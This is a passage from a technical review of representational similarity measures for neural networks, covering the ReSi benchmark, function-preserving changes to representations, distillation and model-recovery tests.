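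Based on these ranks, they recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models, Jaccard overlap for vision models and neighbour-based measures for graphs. Distance correlation resembles CKA but uses tables of distances between inputs instead of inner products. If agreement in outputs matters most, they would choose Jaccard overlap for vision, distance correlation for language and RSA for graphs.

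These ranks are a rough guide at best. On the shortcut test with ResNet-18, 12 of the 24 measures score 1.00 to two decimal places, so a measure that scores 0.99 can rank thirteenth even though the difference hardly matters. On the accuracy test, most scores are close to zero and the order is largely noise, yet the test counts as much as any other. The list also contains near-duplicates. For example, an angular version of Procrustes puts pairs in the same order as Procrustes itself and has identical scores in the paper's example table.

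### Ten networks and 45 pairs

The measures do worst on the accuracy test. In the example table, which also covers a graph network called GraphSAGE, no correlation with accuracy difference exceeds 0.42. Of the 72 correlations (24 measures in three domains), 17 are statistically significant by the usual test, but six of those have the wrong sign, meaning that networks with more similar representations tended to differ more in accuracy.

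The results also vary by architecture. Across the seven vision architectures trained on ImageNet100, CKA's correlation with accuracy difference ranges from −0.26 to 0.36 and averages 0.01. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Procrustes has a correlation of −0.31 for ResNet-18 and 0.44 for ResNet-101.

One reason for this instability is that the 45 pairs contain only ten networks, so one unusual network affects nine pairs. If those nine pairs had both the largest differences in accuracy and the lowest similarity, the rank correlation would be about 0.48 even if accuracy and similarity were unrelated in the other 36. That is higher than any correlation in the example table. Ordinary significance tests treat the pairs as independent. A better test would shuffle the accuracies among the ten networks, recompute all 45 differences each time and count how often the shuffled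 accuracies produce a correlation as high as the real one.

The most striking exception in the benchmark is ViT-L/32, a large image transformer. On CIFAR-100, CKA has a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy difference for this model, and most other measures also do very well. For the smaller ViT-B/32 on the same images, CKA's correlation is −0.17. A few unusual networks may explain the high correlations for ViT-L/32. If some of its runs went badly, almost any measure would distinguish them from the others.

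The same ViT-B/32 networks show why output difference is a better target than accuracy difference. The divergence between their output probabilities has a correlation of 0.81 with CKA and 0.86 with Procrustes. The measures respond to differences in the networks' predictions, but these differences nearly cancel out in accuracy. This is still a fairly easy test, because the classifier computes its output directly from the layer that the measures compare.

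### Random labels and planted shortcuts

The shortcut test resembles the earlier example of one network that recognises animals and another that reads a mark in the corner. For ResNet-18, 17 of the 24 measures have an area of at least 0.97. Because the dots on the test images are random, a network that relies on the dot groups the images by its colour, while one that ignores it groups them by what they show. Even a coarse comparison of geometry can therefore tell the networks apart. On images with correct dots, both networks could group by class, and the difference might largely disappear. The result is good evidence that these measures can detect reliance on different features if the researcher already knows which inputs will expose it.

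In BERT, the areas range only from 0.27 to 0.64. Neighbour overlap still does much better than guessing, with a conformity rate of 87%, while CKA's rate is 70%. The areas may be low because the groups are closer together. The token gives the correct label 55.8%, 88.9% or 100% of the time, so it is a very useful cue in two of the groups. CKA reaches an area of 0.87 for SmolLM2 on the same film reviews, so the difficulty isn't with text in general.

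The random-label test is less well justified, because networks that memorise random labels need not resemble one another. In the graph experiments, each seed also had its own random labels, so networks in the same group memorised different things. Suppose a measure finds that networks trained on correct labels are alike, that those trained with the most random labels differ even from one another, and that the middle group falls in between. Each network in the middle group would then be closer to the correct-label networks than to its own group, and furthest from the networks with the most random labels. The conformity rates would be 100% for the correct-label group, 50% for the middle group and 0% for the group with the most random labels, an average of 50%.

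This seems to have happened with ViT-B/32 on ImageNet100. Procrustes, RSA and distance correlation all have a conformity rate of exactly 50%, but an area of 0.42, about twice what guessing would give. They probably detected a real pattern that the test counts as half wrong. PWCCA separated the same groups perfectly, so the networks within each group share something that the other measures gave little weight.

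A measure can also pass this test by using very little information. One of the 24, concentricity difference, reduces each representation to a single number: how closely the inputs' activations point in the same direction as their average. It scores 0.96 on random labels in BERT, against 0.59 for CKA, but its score of 0.27 on shortcuts in BERT is the lowest of any measure. Memorising labels evidently changes the overall shape of BERT's representations, so a measure that detects only this change can score very well on random labels.

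Klabunde and colleagues checked whether training had produced the intended differences. They trained more groups of models than they needed, compared their accuracies and dropped groups that were not clearly separate. For ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, altering the film reviews made no visible difference to accuracy, so they excluded that case. Most measures scored close to chance on it, as expected if the groups differed little.

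A drawback of this check is that the remaining groups differ in accuracy as well as in training, so a measure might separate them by accuracy without responding to which features they use. Networks with the same accuracy may also work differently inside, as Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge, and a measure that detected such a difference within a group would score worse for it.

### Small choices before the comparison

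ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ in one step. Both subtract each neuron's mean, but only one then scales each representation to the same total size. That step can change the result completely:

| Test and networks | Scaled to equal size | Original size kept |
|---|---|---|
| Output difference, GraphSAGE | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Output difference, ALBERT on film reviews | 0.40 | 0.76 |
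| Random labels, BERT | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Augmentation, ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Scaling removes any information in the overall strength of the activations. This helps when the strength varies for reasons unrelated to the test, and hurts when it reflects something the test is about, as it seems to for BERT models that memorise labels. A researcher who reports only "Procrustes distance" leaves out whether they scaled the activations, which can matter more than the choice between Procrustes and CKA.

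Comparing language models also requires choosing how to represent a whole sentence. Klabunde and colleagues used either the special token that BERT and ALBERT pass to their classifier or the average over all tokens. On MNLI, this choice reverses which architecture CKA works better on, even though the networks are the same. With the special token, CKA's correlation with how often two networks disagree is −0.01 for BERT and 0.57 for ALBERT. With the average, it is 0.33 for BERT and 0.16 for ALBERT.

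### Separating architectures and training methods

Each ReSi test compares only networks that share an architecture. Wu and colleagues instead tested whether measures can recover families of networks with different designs. Their 35 vision models were all trained on ImageNet, so differences in training data can't explain the result. The families include convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with and without labels, and two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin.

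RSA and linear CKA separated the families best, each scoring about 3.9 on *d*′, the measure of separation that Bo and colleagues also used. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons but allows partial matches, scored 3.59. Procrustes scored 2.96, linear regression 2.09, PWCCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. Among the measures that map one network onto another, those with more flexible mappings separated the families less well.

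Whether this weak separation counts against the flexible measures depends on what they are used to find out. If a convolutional network and a transformer contain the same linearly decodable information, a high linear regression score is correct. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation reflects real similarity between the architecture families or a limitation of the measures.

ReSi also gives reason to doubt that stricter matching is generally better. A version of Procrustes that can only reorder neurons, not rotate them, scored 0.72 on shortcuts in ResNet-18, compared with 1.00 for ordinary Procrustes, and 0.41 compared with 0.71 on augmentation. Networks trained from different seeds may carry similar information but mix it differently across neurons. If so, a measure that doesn't allow rotation will exaggerate the differences within a group. RSA, the best single measure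 for separating families, also does not stand out across ReSi as a whole.

Wu and colleagues then combined the measures using similarity network fusion, a technique from genetics and related fields. It builds a graph for each measure that links similar networks, then repeatedly updates each graph using the average of the other measures' graphs and each network's five nearest neighbours. This strengthens links found in several graphs and weakens isolated ones. The average of the final graphs had a *d*′ of 12.42, about three times that of RSA. The same method also separated regions of the visual cortex much better than any single measure.

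Some of this gain could come from tightening the clusters rather than from combining different kinds of evidence, because fusion reinforces links between near neighbours, which makes clusters tighter and raises *d*′. Wu and colleagues found that a plain average of the measures separated the families less well than fusion, but a plain average doesn't tighten clusters in this way. Applying the same neighbour-based updates to RSA alone would show how much the other measures add.

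The fused scores also disagree with part of the ground truth. When Wu and colleagues clustered the models, convolutional networks and transformers trained without labels formed a single group, although the test had counted them as separate families. ConvNeXt and Swin were grouped with models trained to fill in missing parts of images. These groupings may reflect a real effect of training on representations. They also show that the test starts from an assumption that architecture and training method determine which networks are alike, and a measure that departs from it could be correct.

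Fusion also has the practical drawback that the score for two networks depends on which other networks are in the collection, so adding a model can change the score even if the two networks stay the same. Wu and colleagues recommend fusion for finding broad groupings and say that individual measures are still needed to explain what makes two networks similar.

### Measures that combine several layers

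Khandait and Gerken combine layers instead of measures. Their AD-CKA treats each layer as a random walk between inputs and multiplies the walks. It did well on the antonym stress test. They also propose a simpler "multi-scale" version of CKA that takes several steps of the walk within one layer.

A short calculation shows what both do. Let *C* be a layer's table of inner products after centring, and let *J* be a table in which every entry is 1/*n*. The table of step probabilities is

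$$P=J+\alpha C$$

with α small enough that no entry is negative. The rows and columns of *C* add up to zero, so *JC* and *CJ* are both zero, and taking *t* steps gives

$$P^t=J+\alpha^tC^t$$

CKA removes *J* by centring and ignores the factor α*ᵗ*. A two-step CKA is therefore ordinary CKA with the variance of every direction squared, which worsens CKA's main weakness by giving even more weight to the strongest directions. In the earlier example, where B has lost 50 of A's 51 directions, the CKA between A and B rises from 0.990 to 0.999996.

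In the experiments, the two-step score makes up only a third of multi-scale CKA and the ordinary score makes up the rest, so the results are close to those of ordinary CKA. On the accuracy test with ImageNet100, multi-scale CKA had the highest correlation of any measure for ResNet-18, but only slightly higher than ordinary CKA (0.38 against 0.36). For ResNet-101, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.16.

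Multiplying different layers gives *J* plus a multiple of the product of their centred tables, so a pattern has to be strong in every chosen layer to remain strong in the result. But each multiplication also brings the product closer to *J*, which contains no information about the network. Khandait and Gerken therefore use at most eight layers, so for a deep network the measure compares only a sample of the layers.

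AD-CKA and a matching version of distance correlation, AD-DistCorr, had some of the best results on ReSi's film-review task. The same measures did badly on MNLI, as the results for SmolLM2 show:

| Measure | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, MNLI | Outputs, film reviews | Outputs, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, last layer | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Distance correlation, last layer | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
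| AD-CKA | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| AD-DistCorr | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.74 | −0.34 |

Both tasks used the same layers, so a different choice of layers can't explain the drop. ALBERT doesn't show the gain even on film reviews, where AD-CKA's correlation with accuracy difference is 0.14, compared with 0.66 for ordinary CKA. In vision, AD-DistCorr beat all 24 of ReSi's original measures on two older convolutional networks, VGG11 and VGG19, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.19. Its correlations were negative for both image transformers.

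Khandait and Gerken argue that the comparison with single-layer measures is fair because the networks, data and scoring are unchanged and the aim is to test whether several layers carry more information than one. That is reasonable for this question, since accuracy is a property of the whole network and a measure need not predict it from the last layer alone.

The comparison is less fair as a test of the formulas themselves, because the older measures had to use the last layer, while the new ones used layers that Khandait and Gerken selected separately for each architecture and test. In the accuracy test, they used layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT but only layers 17, 21 and 24 of SmolLM2's 24 layers. They describe broad coverage as the most effective choice for language models, but the SmolLM2 selection covers only the last third of the network. With so few networks, trying several selections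 could easily produce a correlation that doesn't carry over to another task. The antonym result is better evidence on this point because AD-CKA used all eight layers, so no selection was involved.

As with the antonym test, averaging ordinary CKA over the same layers would make the comparison fairer. Choosing the layers on one dataset and reporting results on another would also help. If AD-CKA still did better, its advantage would have to come from multiplying the layers.

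Some of the other gains may come from differences in how the researchers ran the test. On shortcuts in BERT, every measure that Khandait and Gerken ran themselves scored at least 0.96, including a standard version of CKA that gives more weight to near neighbours. The scores they took from ReSi were all 0.64 or lower. Multi-scale CKA scored 1.00 and linear CKA scored 0.38, even though linear CKA makes up two-thirds of the multi-scale score. A difference in the networks or inputs is a more likely cause of this gap than an improvement in the measure, and rerunning linear CKA in the same set-up would settle the question.

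## Can networks compute the same function with different representations, or the reverse?

Two networks can compute the same function with different representations. The simplest example is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which turns an input *x* into a hidden representation *W*₁*x* and then into an output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. We can multiply the hidden representation by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer without affecting the function. Scaling one hidden unit by ten in this way can lower the network's linear CKA with the original to 0.71.

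Suppose the network has two uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1, and it copies each through its own hidden unit to its own output. If we multiply the first hidden unit by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the outputs stay the same, but that unit's variance rises from 1 to 100. Linear CKA between the old and new hidden layers is

$$\frac{1\cdot 100+1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}}\approx 0.71$$

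Silencing one of two equal units, as in an earlier example, can give the same CKA score as rescaling one, so CKA can't distinguish a harmless rescaling from the loss of half the layer's information. In a layer of 100 such units, scaling one by ten lowers CKA to 0.20, while CCA stays at 1 because rescaling doesn't affect it.

It is just as easy to construct networks that have the same representations but compute different functions. For example, two networks can have identical hidden layers, with one outputting the first hidden unit and the other outputting the second. Every similarity measure gives the hidden layers a perfect score, but if the two units are uncorrelated, so are the networks' outputs.

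### What fixes the representation?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom the hidden layer has in two-layer linear networks. They considered all the weights that reach the lowest possible squared error on the training data, and picked out four families of solutions:

| Family | What it minimises, besides training error | Do the data fix the inner products between inputs? |
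|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | size of the whole map, ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖² | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | hidden activity and output weights, ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | all weights, ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | yes |

In the first two families, the hidden layer can have almost any geometry. For a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. In the last two families, the hidden layer is fixed apart from rotations and reflections. Braun and colleagues call these fixed representations task-specific and the unconstrained ones task-agnostic.

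The two task-specific families generally have different geometries, so even two economical networks that compute the same function can have an imperfect RSA score. The geometries are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Braun and colleagues tested how this affects similarity scores by taking random walks through the solutions, changing the weights while keeping the function fixed. RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function, while scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. With linear regression, how well one network predicted another depended mainly on which families they came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks were good predictors because they also carried input information that the task didn't need.

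One might expect good generalisation or robustness to noisy inputs to narrow the choice. Neither does, because both depend only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, which a compensated change to the hidden layer leaves alone. Noise in the weights is different. If we add random errors *E*₁ and *E*₂ to the two weight matrices, the output changes by

$$W_2E_1x+E_2W_1x+E_2E_1x$$

Large output weights amplify the first term and large hidden activity amplifies the second, while the third doesn't depend on the original weights. The errors are independent and average zero, so the expected squared error rises with ‖*W*₂‖² and ‖*W*₁*X*‖². With the noise suitably scaled, the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum of these two quantities.

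In the copying network, multiplying a hidden unit by *c* and its output weight by 1/*c* makes its contribution to the network's sensitivity to weight noise *c*² + 1/*c*², which is 2 when *c* is 1 and 100.01 when *c* is 10. A network that has to tolerate noisy weights therefore can't rescale its units freely, although it can still rotate its hidden layer without becoming more sensitive to noise. This partly supports measures like CKA and Procrustes, which ignore rotation but react to stretching, if training favours noise-tolerant solutions. Penalties on large weights push networks towards such solutions, but Braun and colleagues don't analyse how training reaches a solution.

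### More freedom in wider networks

Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights so that the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same, although the class probabilities and the predictions for new images could change. They also altered the geometry of the representations in ways that preserve the function exactly, such as adding units whose output the rest of the network doesn't use.

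*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. It shows that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The table of inner products between inputs then splits into an essential part, from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features that cancel out or don't feed into the output.

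A wider layer can hold more auxiliary features. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible RSA scores against a fixed reference grows with width until it reaches a limit. That limit doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If the reference is itself a network of the same type, the upper limit is 1. We could copy its hidden units into our network, give them outgoing weights of zero so they don't affect the output, and scale up their activity until they dominate the comparison.

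With high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, scores arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 are normally possible for any reference. However, to guarantee the full range for 1,000 inputs, the proof requires about half a million more units than the function needs. Copying a particular reference network takes only as many extra units as that network has.

These constructions show which representations the function permits, but training is unlikely to produce them because little in training favors keeping very active units whose output is unused. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes the auxiliary part and scales each remaining feature by its contribution to the output. The geometry is then unique again, whatever the layer's width.

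### What a network outputs and what one could decode from it

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. The sufficiency result seems to contradict the fact that two networks with identical hidden layers can have unrelated outputs.

The answer is in the definitions. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ functionally similar for a task *Y* if

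$$I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=0$$

This means that once we know one representation, the other adds no information about the correct answer *Y*. The paper calls two representations representationally similar if the same holds with the input *X* in place of *Y*. The correct answer is a function of the input, so two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The paper states that the networks' actual predictions need not match.

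Three small examples show how the definitions differ:

| Two networks | Linear CKA | Same outputs? | Same information in the hidden layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit scaled by ten and compensated | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| Identical hidden layers, different units read out | 1 | no | yes |
| One network also carries a second input that neither uses | 0.71 | yes | about the task, but not about the whole input |

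By Braun and colleagues' definition, the networks in the second row have similar representations but different functions, while Almudévar and Ortega count them as functionally similar because either output can be decoded from either hidden layer. The third row is why Almudévar and Ortega say representational similarity isn't necessary for functional similarity. Both conclusions are correct for the questions the papers address, but only Braun and colleagues' definition bears on whether two networks behave alike.

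Almudévar and Ortega also make similarity depend on which decoders are allowed. In the first row, a linear map reconstructs each hidden layer perfectly from the other. If only rotation and uniform rescaling are allowed, the best reconstruction explains 60% of the variance.

Tests of the theory covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. Functional similarity was a classifier's accuracy when it received activations from another network through a trained connecting layer, divided by its original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity had high ratios too, as expected if high representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Among fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked how well one layer could be reconstructed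 from another by rotation and rescaling (*R*² of 0.94 and 0.91).

The proof covers only perfect similarity, and a score slightly below 1 guarantees much less. If the answer to some task lies in a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance, a reconstruction that explains 99% could lose it completely. The experiments probably did not test this severely, because they used the classes the networks were trained to separate, or broader groups of those classes. Differences between such classes tend to account for much of the variance.

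### Near-identical predictions

Much of the freedom described so far comes from changes that later weights can undo. The last hidden layer leaves less room for such changes. In a language model, the probability of each possible next word depends on the inner product between the last hidden representation and a vector for that word. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their last hidden layers must be related by an invertible linear map. This known result assumes that the layers have the same width and that the representations and word vectors span the whole space, which is possible only if there are more words than dimensions.

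The result no longer holds when the probabilities are merely very close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's. They constructed pairs of models that arranged the clusters of inputs for different labels in different orders, then lengthened the label vectors so that both models became more certain. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the models' representations never rose above 0.001, so rescaling can't explain the difference between those representations.

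KL divergence can be close to zero despite this difference because it gives almost no weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and "chair" one in a billion, and another model swaps them. Each log-probability changes by 6.9, but the divergence is only about 0.000007. Two models can therefore both be nearly certain that a picture shows a cat and still arrange all the other classes differently around the cat class.

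Something like this also happens in training. The same study trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers whose last hidden layer had only two dimensions. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, and their average canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without making near-identical predictions. The narrow layer probably also exaggerates the effect, since there are few ways to arrange ten clusters in a plane without separating some natural neighbours. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar predictions and representations.

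A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows which kind of closeness is enough. It compares logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, after subtracting their average. If *d* is the root-mean-square distance between two models' logits and *m* is the width of the last hidden layer, then

$$\text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

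where *μ*ₘ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their *m* main directions. KL divergence also gives a bound if no probability falls below some minimum, but it is too weak to be useful. With a minimum of one in a million, the squared logit distance could be as large as 760 million times the divergence.

This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. On an artificial dataset, students trained to minimise KL divergence matched their teachers' accuracy of 99.9%, but their mean CCA with the teachers was 0.58. Students trained to match the logits had the same accuracy and a mean CCA of 0.999. On pictures of birds, probes recovered attributes such as crest colour much better from the logit-trained students than from the KL-trained ones, for which the probes did little better than chance.

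However, the logit-trained students' predictions were also closer to their teachers' in KL divergence on both of these datasets, so the comparison does not quite hold closeness of predictions fixed, and some of the gain may come from more successful training. The safest conclusion is that a student can reach its teacher's accuracy without learning the same representation, even up to a linear map.

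### Features that matter equally but take up unequal variance

The opposite error, a high similarity score for networks that compute different things, can also arise without a special construction. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to report two independent features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature determined one output, and the networks learned both perfectly.

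In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for about 5%, although both had the same role in the output. In a plot of the two strongest directions, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

One cause is the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features' shares but didn't close it. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different intermediate patterns. For example, it can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking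 each of the two possible cases separately. The gap disappeared when the 2024 study trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern over its four inputs.

The difference in variance between easy and hard features has a large effect on similarity scores. If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one and we ignore everything else in the layer, a network that computes both has a CKA of 0.995 with one that computes only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that computes only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA in trained networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, while networks trained only on the hard feature did not look very similar even to one another.

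Choosing a different measure may not solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance would count the hard feature fully, but it would also count noise. With only two outputs, only two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the network's behaviour, and the activations alone don't identify them. The 2025 paper recommends first describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then looking for the representations that cause each part of it.

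That paper also gives an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is correct but looks meaningless without the key. This shows what is possible, but trained networks are unlikely to work this way because such calculations are very slow.

### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

If a network's function constrains its representations so little, it is surprising that trained networks are as similar as they are. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the networks may mainly share the easiest features. A more optimistic explanation is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed informally in 2024. It holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more likely to be alike.

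Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about matching neurons, described earlier, assumes that the networks already match linearly in two neighbouring layers. Their "zippering" theorem starts from a linear match at the last layer compared. By a similar argument about the nonlinearity, the layer before must match too, and so on back towards the input. The networks have to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one.

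Real networks match only approximately, and the error can grow at each step. For a match of quality *θ* (where 1 is perfect), the share of neurons that must match at layer *r* is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell} L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r}$$

where *e* is the mismatch at the last layer, *d*ᵣ is the width of layer *r*, and each *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step backwards. If *L* is 2 for each of five steps, the squared error grows by a factor of 1,024. With 512 neurons and *θ* at 0.9, the guarantee is then empty unless *e*² is below 0.005. Yamins and Nayebi haven't yet calculated these constants for standard architectures.

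The theorem explains how a linear match at the last layer would spread backwards through minimal networks, but hard tasks alone don't guarantee that match. Nielsen and colleagues show that two networks can solve the same task well, with almost identical predictions, without matching linearly at the last layer.

Minimality is the main point of dispute. Theiss and colleagues argue that contravariance need not hold for networks with more units than they need. If developers make networks larger as tasks get harder, the range of possible solutions may not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi reply that having spare parameters doesn't mean having spare units in each layer, and that large language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a layer can become more useful as it widens and still contain many redundant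 units. Pruning layers, or retraining them at smaller widths, would show how much of each layer the task requires.

The theory also appears to conflict with Bo and colleagues' finding that RSA and CKA follow behaviour better than linear regression does. Yamins and Nayebi expect ridge regression to follow behaviour more closely than RSA and CKA among networks that do well on hard tasks, because ridge regression can compensate for redundant units. They point out that many of the networks Bo and colleagues used have random weights and perform poorly, so the theory doesn't apply to them.

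This defence is reasonable, since the contrast between trained and untrained networks could explain much of regression's poor result, but it only removes a counterexample. Direct support would require showing that, in a collection of accurate networks, ridge regression predicts shared errors better than RSA and CKA do. Even then, regression scores usually weight each direction by its variance, so a feature with 5% of the variance could be essential to a network's behaviour but hardly affect the score.

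## Can a measure pick out the network that actually produced the data?

Neuroscientists often score many artificial networks against brain recordings and treat the winner as the best model of how the brain works. They can't check that conclusion directly, because nobody knows the brain's design in enough detail. A recovery test replaces the brain with an artificial network whose design is known. The researcher treats this network's activations or answers as data from an unknown system and scores candidate networks against them. The candidates include the true network, usually as a copy trained from a different random seed, and a sound procedure should give it the highest score. The researcher repeats the test with each of *N* candidates as the hidden source to measure recovery accuracy, which would be 1/*N* by guessing.

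### Recovering an architecture

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran this test on six image classifiers. Three were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), and the others were a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. They showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer because electrodes reach only some of a brain's neurons. For linear regression, they predicted each target unit's response from each of a candidate's layers and took the median correlation from the best layer.

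Linear CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, although some rivals came close. Linear regression did so for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some ResNet18 layers, it ranked CORnet-S first, so a researcher who didn't know the answer would have concluded that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks.

These conditions were unusually favourable because the activations had no noise and the correct architecture was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues also left out the target's exact architecture and tested whether comparing the target with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers would show which family it belonged to. The scores of the two families overlapped heavily. For ResNet34, the difference between the families was not statistically significant in seven layers under CKA and six under regression.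 For the transformer ViT-L/16, it was not significant in seven layers under CKA and one under regression. Regression was therefore somewhat better at identifying the family, although CKA was better at finding the exact architecture. Even the layers that did separate the families are weak evidence about convolution or attention themselves, because the candidates included close relatives of each target, such as ResNet18 and ResNet50 for ResNet34.

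The images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how far the correct network stood out with an identifiability index,

$$\frac{s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{others}}}{s_{\text{true}}+\bar s_{\text{others}}}$$

where *s* is a similarity score and the bar is an average over the wrong candidates. The index can be positive even if one wrong candidate wins, as long as the others score badly. It was lower for pictures of texture and noise than for synthetic objects or ordinary photographs. Han and colleagues recommend more natural images, but they had only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each other kind. Uncorrected CKA has a high chance level with so few inputs, and regression has less data to learn from, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

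Recovery tests also show that a high score means little by itself. AlexNet's regression scores against recordings from the monkey visual cortex were about as high as its scores against another AlexNet, so a score that high doesn't show that the target is an AlexNet. Some targets are easier to predict than others, and Cloos and colleagues likewise found that what counts as a good score depends on the dataset and the measure.

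### Recovery from noisy judgments

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise and used answers instead of activations. Their test was based on THINGS, a collection of 1,854 photographs of objects. In the original experiment, people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. A network can do the same task if we treat the image outside its most similar pair as the odd one. With *X* as the network's representation and *W* as a matrix that reweights and mixes its features, the probability of choosing image *a* from *a*, *b* and *c* is

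$$P(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}},\qquad S=XW(XW)^{\top}$$

A larger *T* makes the choices more random.

Avitan and Golan first fitted *W* for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments, and set *T* so that the simulated answers varied as much as people's. They then used one model to generate answers to new triplets. They fitted a new *W* to those answers for each of the 20 models, including the one that had generated them, and used each model to predict choices about images left out of the fitting. They ran 600 such simulations for each amount of data. Guessing which of the 20 models had generated the answers would be right 5% of the time.

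| Trials for fitting | Candidates | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 20 | below 20% |
| 100,000 | 20 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | below 80% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | about 70% |

A version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, often scored highest on data that other models had generated. The hardest models to recover tended to be those whose geometry had changed most when Avitan and Golan fitted them to human judgments. To reproduce its own answers, such a model must relearn that large change from limited data, while the fitting procedure penalises departures from its original geometry. A model that starts closer to human judgments needs a smaller change.

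Unequal numbers of parameters don't seem to be the cause, since reducing every model to 500 dimensions didn't improve recovery. The limited number of photographs may be part of the cause. Each fit used only about 990, so millions of extra trials mostly added judgments about the same images.

Restricting *W* made the true model easier to recover but made the models worse at predicting human choices. With no fitting at all, their predictions were much worse. With a full matrix, several models came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and no single model was significantly better than the rest. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore mean choosing the one that was worst at telling models apart.

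Part of this trade-off comes from how Avitan and Golan simulated the data. They used the same restriction on *W* to generate the answers and to evaluate the candidates. Fitting 20 models freely to the same human judgments makes their answers more alike, so the models would be harder to distinguish even under a stricter evaluation. Real comparisons face a similar difficulty, but the drop in recovery isn't due to flexible evaluation alone.

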